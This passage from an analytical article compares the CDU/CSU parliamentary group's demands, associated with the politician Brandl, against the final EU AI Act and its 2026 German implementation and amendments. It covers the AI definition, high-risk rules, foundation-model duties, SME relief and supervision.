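The Parliament's negotiators rejected this because they wanted duties that an authority could enforce from the start, at least for the most powerful models. They also worried about companies that build on a model and depend on its maker for information. A model card might help, but such a company would have little recourse if the card was incomplete.

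I think the Parliament had the better argument on enforcement, although the three governments were right that nobody knew yet which tests made sense. The law could have dealt with that by setting the duty and leaving the technical details to be updated later.

### How the paper compares with what Brandl wanted

The paper met much of Brandl's October demand. He had asked for a government position, and the paper provided one. He had also wanted a law that would allow more AI development in Europe, and the three governments gave that aim as their reason for sparing model developers. Under the paper's proposals, Aleph Alpha, the company he had quoted, would have faced no penalties at first.

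On documentation, the government was arguably more lenient toward developers than the opposition was. The CDU/CSU accepted documentation duties for very large developers in its motion, whereas the joint paper left much of the content of the model cards to the developers.

The paper did little to reduce the uncertainty Brandl had described among German companies, because it left the rules on high-risk systems in place. It also added some uncertainty, because developers could not know what the codes would contain or when penalties might follow. Three large member states were now openly opposing the Parliament less than three weeks before the last trilogue, which put the whole agreement at risk.

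Brandl is not known to have endorsed or rejected the paper. His question of 15 November suggests some sympathy for its aim, but he asked it before the text was public.

### After the agreement

The trilogue ended on 8 December with binding duties for the makers of general-purpose AI models, so Germany did not get pure self-regulation. Brandl's only known reaction came in the digital committee on 13 December, where he asked about procedure. Like his October criticism, his questions were about who was responsible. They do not show whether he considered the result good or bad.

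The division among the ministries affected Germany's position again in January 2024, when the government hesitated for weeks to approve the finished text. This was mainly because Wissing's ministry had reservations, although according to Brandl the minister had no say. The government settled the dispute at the end of the month, and on 2 February the member states approved the law unanimously.

Brandl is not known to have issued a press statement on the December 2023 agreement or on Germany's hesitation and approval in early 2024, although this would have been an obvious time to renew his criticism or say whether Germany should agree.

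## His group's demands compared with the final text

Brandl said little about individual articles of the AI Act, so two motions by his group are the best guide to what his side wanted changed. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion made 15 numbered demands in the first, on 27 September 2022, while the member states were still working on their version. It made 23 in the second, on 4 July 2023, during the trilogue. Both are texts of the whole group rather than Brandl's own, although he defended the second.

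The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) shows that on 15 November three other committees joined the digital committee in recommending that the 2023 motion be rejected. Each party voted the same way in all four committees, but their reasons differed. The FDP thought many of the points important but felt that civil rights were missing, especially limits on face recognition. The AfD found several demands sensible and many others too abstract to judge, although the motion cites specific articles and paragraphs. The Bundestag is not known to have held a final plenary vote on the motion.

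Some of the group's demands were also in the Council's version, so a match between a demand and the final Act is only weak evidence of the group's influence.

### Which software counts as AI

The group wanted the law to cover less software. In 2022 it asked for conventional programs to be left out, and in 2023 it asked for a definition centred on machine learning, where a program derives patterns from data. The Council's and the Parliament's versions both still included logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules that people write down. The group feared that this would create new duties for applications already in use.

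Article 3 of the final text, *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2024), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The law firm Taylor Wessing traced this wording to the OECD in *Analyse des Durchbruchs beim Trilog des AI Act* (2023). An explanatory recital excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, but expressly includes logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

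The group got the exclusion of simple software it wanted, but not the focus on machine learning. A payroll program that applies a fixed tax formula is outside the Act, but a medical program that combines hundreds of stored facts to suggest a diagnosis can be covered even if it has never learned from data.

The KI Bundesverband (2024) was also unhappy with the definition in January 2024, but it warned that the failure of the whole law might do more damage than the definition, because companies would face months of uncertainty.

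### When a use is high-risk

The group accepted the risk-based approach and said it wanted to protect it. In 2023 it objected to environmental harm as a new criterion in the Parliament's version of Article 6. It argued that almost every AI application might then be classified as high-risk, which would undermine the logic of the law.

This claim was exaggerated, because the Parliament had applied the criterion only to critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. The final Article 6 dropped the criterion anyway and refers to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the group wanted.

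A demand from 2022 probably matters more for companies. The group wanted systems in a listed field to count as high-risk only after an extra check on how much the system's output matters to a decision, how directly it takes effect, and whether a human can review it.

The final Act has a similar filter. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts job applications into a uniform file format could qualify for this exception, but the exception never applies to systems that profile people, such as a program that ranks the applicants. Providers who use the exception must document their reasons.

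The group had less success with the list of high-risk uses. It wanted education covered only where AI helps decide who gets into a school or university, and wanted to leave out software that merely supports learning. Annex III of the final Act also covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results are used to steer the learning process. Learning software such as a maths program that tests a pupil and picks the next exercises could therefore be high-risk.

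The group wanted to remove targeted job advertisements from the high-risk list. It said employers needed room for new selection methods that focus on current skills, particularly when hiring abroad. The final Act kept them on the list. The group had called their inclusion a tightening, but the Commission's 2021 proposal had already listed the advertising of vacancies.

The Left objected in committee that such systems already showed risks of discrimination. It had the better argument, because someone who is never shown an advertisement cannot apply and is unlikely to find out why they weren't shown it. The group's reason also fit the case poorly, since choosing who sees a vacancy is a different task from judging an applicant's skills.

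### The fundamental rights assessment

The Parliament's Article 29a would have made organisations assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The group wanted to delete the article, arguing that the law already protected these rights sufficiently and that the article was far more detailed than existing standards. As a fallback, the group asked the negotiators to drop a six-week consultation and to align the assessment with the one that data protection law already requires.

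The group did not get its main demand, but it got most of its fallback position. Article 27 of the final Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to check creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most other private employers do not need one. The final text omits the six-week consultation and allows an organisation to build on its existing data protection assessment.

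There is good reason to require a separate check from a body such as a job centre. The job centre knows that it will use a system on people who speak little German and have nobody to help them appeal. The system's maker must look for risks to fundamental rights, but may not know this. It is harder to justify demanding the same paperwork from every company that uses a high-risk system, and the final text does not do so.

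### Foundation models under the two schemes

The group wanted the documentation duties for foundation models in the Parliament's Article 28b to apply only to very large developers, named on a list according to clear criteria. It took the idea from the Digital Services Act, which places special duties on online platforms with a very large number of users. Other developers would have to follow only the rules for systems that are not high-risk. The group also wanted to delete the copyright duties, because it thought they belonged in the EU's copyright directive.

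The final Act also has two levels, but the lower one includes duties. Under Article 53, all makers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the upper level.

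The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable or widespread enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its maker can contest this, and the Commission can also assign models that fall below the threshold to the upper level. Article 55 requires makers of upper-level models to test them, including by trying to make them fail, to reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models against cyberattacks.

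For example, suppose a company in Leipzig trains a language model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, on 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb multiplies the two figures and then multiplies the result by six:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^23 operations

That is about 5 percent of the threshold, but still enough to count as a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, which use 10^23 operations as a rough lower limit. The Commission adopted the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and the duties for model makers began to apply on 2 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

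The Leipzig company sells access to its model to a customer who builds a tool for screening job applicants. Assuming that it is too small for the group's list and does not release the model as open source, the two schemes compare as follows:

| Duty | Group's motion of 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker documents the model for authorities | No | Yes |
| Model maker informs the customer about the model's abilities and limits | No | Yes |
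| Model maker has a copyright policy and publishes a summary of training content | No, general copyright law applies | Yes |
| Model maker tests for systemic risks and reports serious incidents | No | No |
| Customer meets the high-risk requirements for the screening tool | Yes | Yes |

The group's scheme would have saved the Leipzig company work, but its customer would have had to document a high-risk system without any right under these rules to information about the model inside it. The customer could have asked for a contract clause requiring that information, or switched to a large American model, whose maker would have had to supply the documents by law. An exemption meant to help European developers might therefore have driven customers away from them.

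It also fit poorly with the group's own aims. In 2022 the group had asked the negotiators to accommodate companies that lack the data they need to comply because they buy in their technology. In 2023 it wrote that buyers of foundation models should be able to meet their obligations. The final Act serves that aim better, although it leaves small developers with more paperwork.

The final text also kept the copyright duties. The required policy largely refers back to the copyright directive, which lets authors and publishers opt their works out of automated analysis. The group's complaint about double regulation therefore has some merit for the policy, but not for the public summary, which the directive did not require.

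The final text met one of the group's smaller demands, that the rules keep up with the technology. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, which is useful because better training methods can make a model more capable without more computing.

### Relief for small companies

The group asked for lighter documentation for start-ups and other SMEs, better access to the bodies that write technical standards, and simpler test environments. It got something on each point. Small companies may submit their technical documentation for high-risk systems on a simplified form. Authorities must help them take part in standard-setting, and conformity assessment fees must reflect their size. The group also wanted an EU portal for all the formalities of doing business in another member state, but the Act provides only a platform with information about the Act.

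The rules on fines may matter more than any of this. A provider that breaks the high-risk requirements can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of 4 million euros risks at most 120,000 euros. Brandl had complained in October 2023 that companies did not know what they risked if they failed to meet a requirement, and the final law at least gives them a figure for fines.

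The test environments, known as regulatory sandboxes, let a company develop and try out its system under the supervision of an authority. Patrick Glauner, the professor who had criticised the law in 2022, explained at an expert hearing on 15 May 2024 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024) that the Act's requirements still apply inside a sandbox, although the authority can refrain from imposing fines. Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU called sandboxes perhaps only a second-best solution, since companies should be able to innovate in the real world too. Her group had also wanted easier use of data in sandboxes. The final Act allows developers to reuse personal data there only for certain purposes in the public interest, such as health care, and under strict conditions.

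The cost of compliance for a small company is uncertain. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated 6,000 to 7,000 euros for an average high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, plus 3,000 to 7,500 euros for verification. Nicole Büttner-Thiel, deputy chair of the German start-up association and founder of an AI company, told the hearing that she did not want a start-up's first five employees all to be working on compliance.

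That is an interested party's image, not a measurement, but she also named a problem that does not show up in an average. Young companies often change their product and its intended use while they look for a market. Under the Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system can require a new conformity assessment, so a start-up may pay for several assessments before it earns anything. She proposed admitting whole companies to the sandboxes so that they would not have to negotiate each use separately.

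### Supervision and Brandl's silence in 2024

In 2023 the group demanded that all member states interpret and enforce the Act in the same way. It feared a repeat of data protection law, where it thought strict interpretation and scattered authorities had put Germany at a disadvantage. It also opposed large new authorities in Brussels. The Greens called this inconsistent, arguing that somebody has to ensure uniform enforcement.

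Under the final Act, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities mainly supervise AI systems. The group had warned of a sprawling structure, but a Commission official told the May 2024 hearing that the office would have only around 100 staff.

Some evidence supported the group's fear of uneven enforcement. Robert Kilian, a board member of the KI Bundesverband, said founders had told him that dealings with data protection authorities were much more intensive in Berlin or Hamburg than in Munich. He therefore preferred a single federal authority for AI. His account is anecdotal, but it shows that uneven enforcement of the same law can be a problem even within Germany.

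Brandl was still on the committee, but Kemmer used both of the group's question slots at the hearing. Brandl is not known to have commented in 2024 on the adopted text or on how Germany should apply it.

In the inquiry *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (Deutscher Bundestag, 29 August 2024), his group complained that the government had still not presented a draft for the supervisory structure. Germany had to have that structure in place by 2 August 2025.

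### The changes of 2026

Germany missed that deadline, which fell less than three months after Merz became chancellor in May 2025. His cabinet did not adopt a bill until February 2026. The previous government bears much of the blame, but the group's own government was not especially quick either.

The Bundestag voted on the implementing law on 11 June 2026. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German states, consented in July (Pappelbaum, 2026, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*). The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central supervisor for AI. According to the government's bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, staff for the new tasks costs the agency about 3.7 million euros a year.

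The bill only partly meets the demand for unified supervision. According to KI Bundesverband's *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), the financial regulator stays responsible for AI in finance, and 16 state authorities stay responsible in fields such as education and social affairs. A company that sells learning software across Germany may therefore still face different interpretations of the rules. The bill also gives small companies an advice centre at the Federal Network Agency and access to a national test environment. If a company applies to test a system under real conditions and hears nothing for 30 days, it has permission.

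On 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken some of the AI Act's duties for industry and postpone others (Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The amendment took effect in July. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

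The group had not asked for a delay in either motion. A delay gives small companies time to prepare, but it prolongs the uncertainty Brandl had complained about, particularly for those that had already started to adapt.

The amendment comes closer than the original Act to the group's demands on double regulation. In 2023 the group wanted the AI Act to rely on existing rules for each industry wherever possible, and gave medical devices as its example. The original Act let manufacturers combine some of the paperwork, and the amendment has now reduced the overlap with the EU's rules for machinery.
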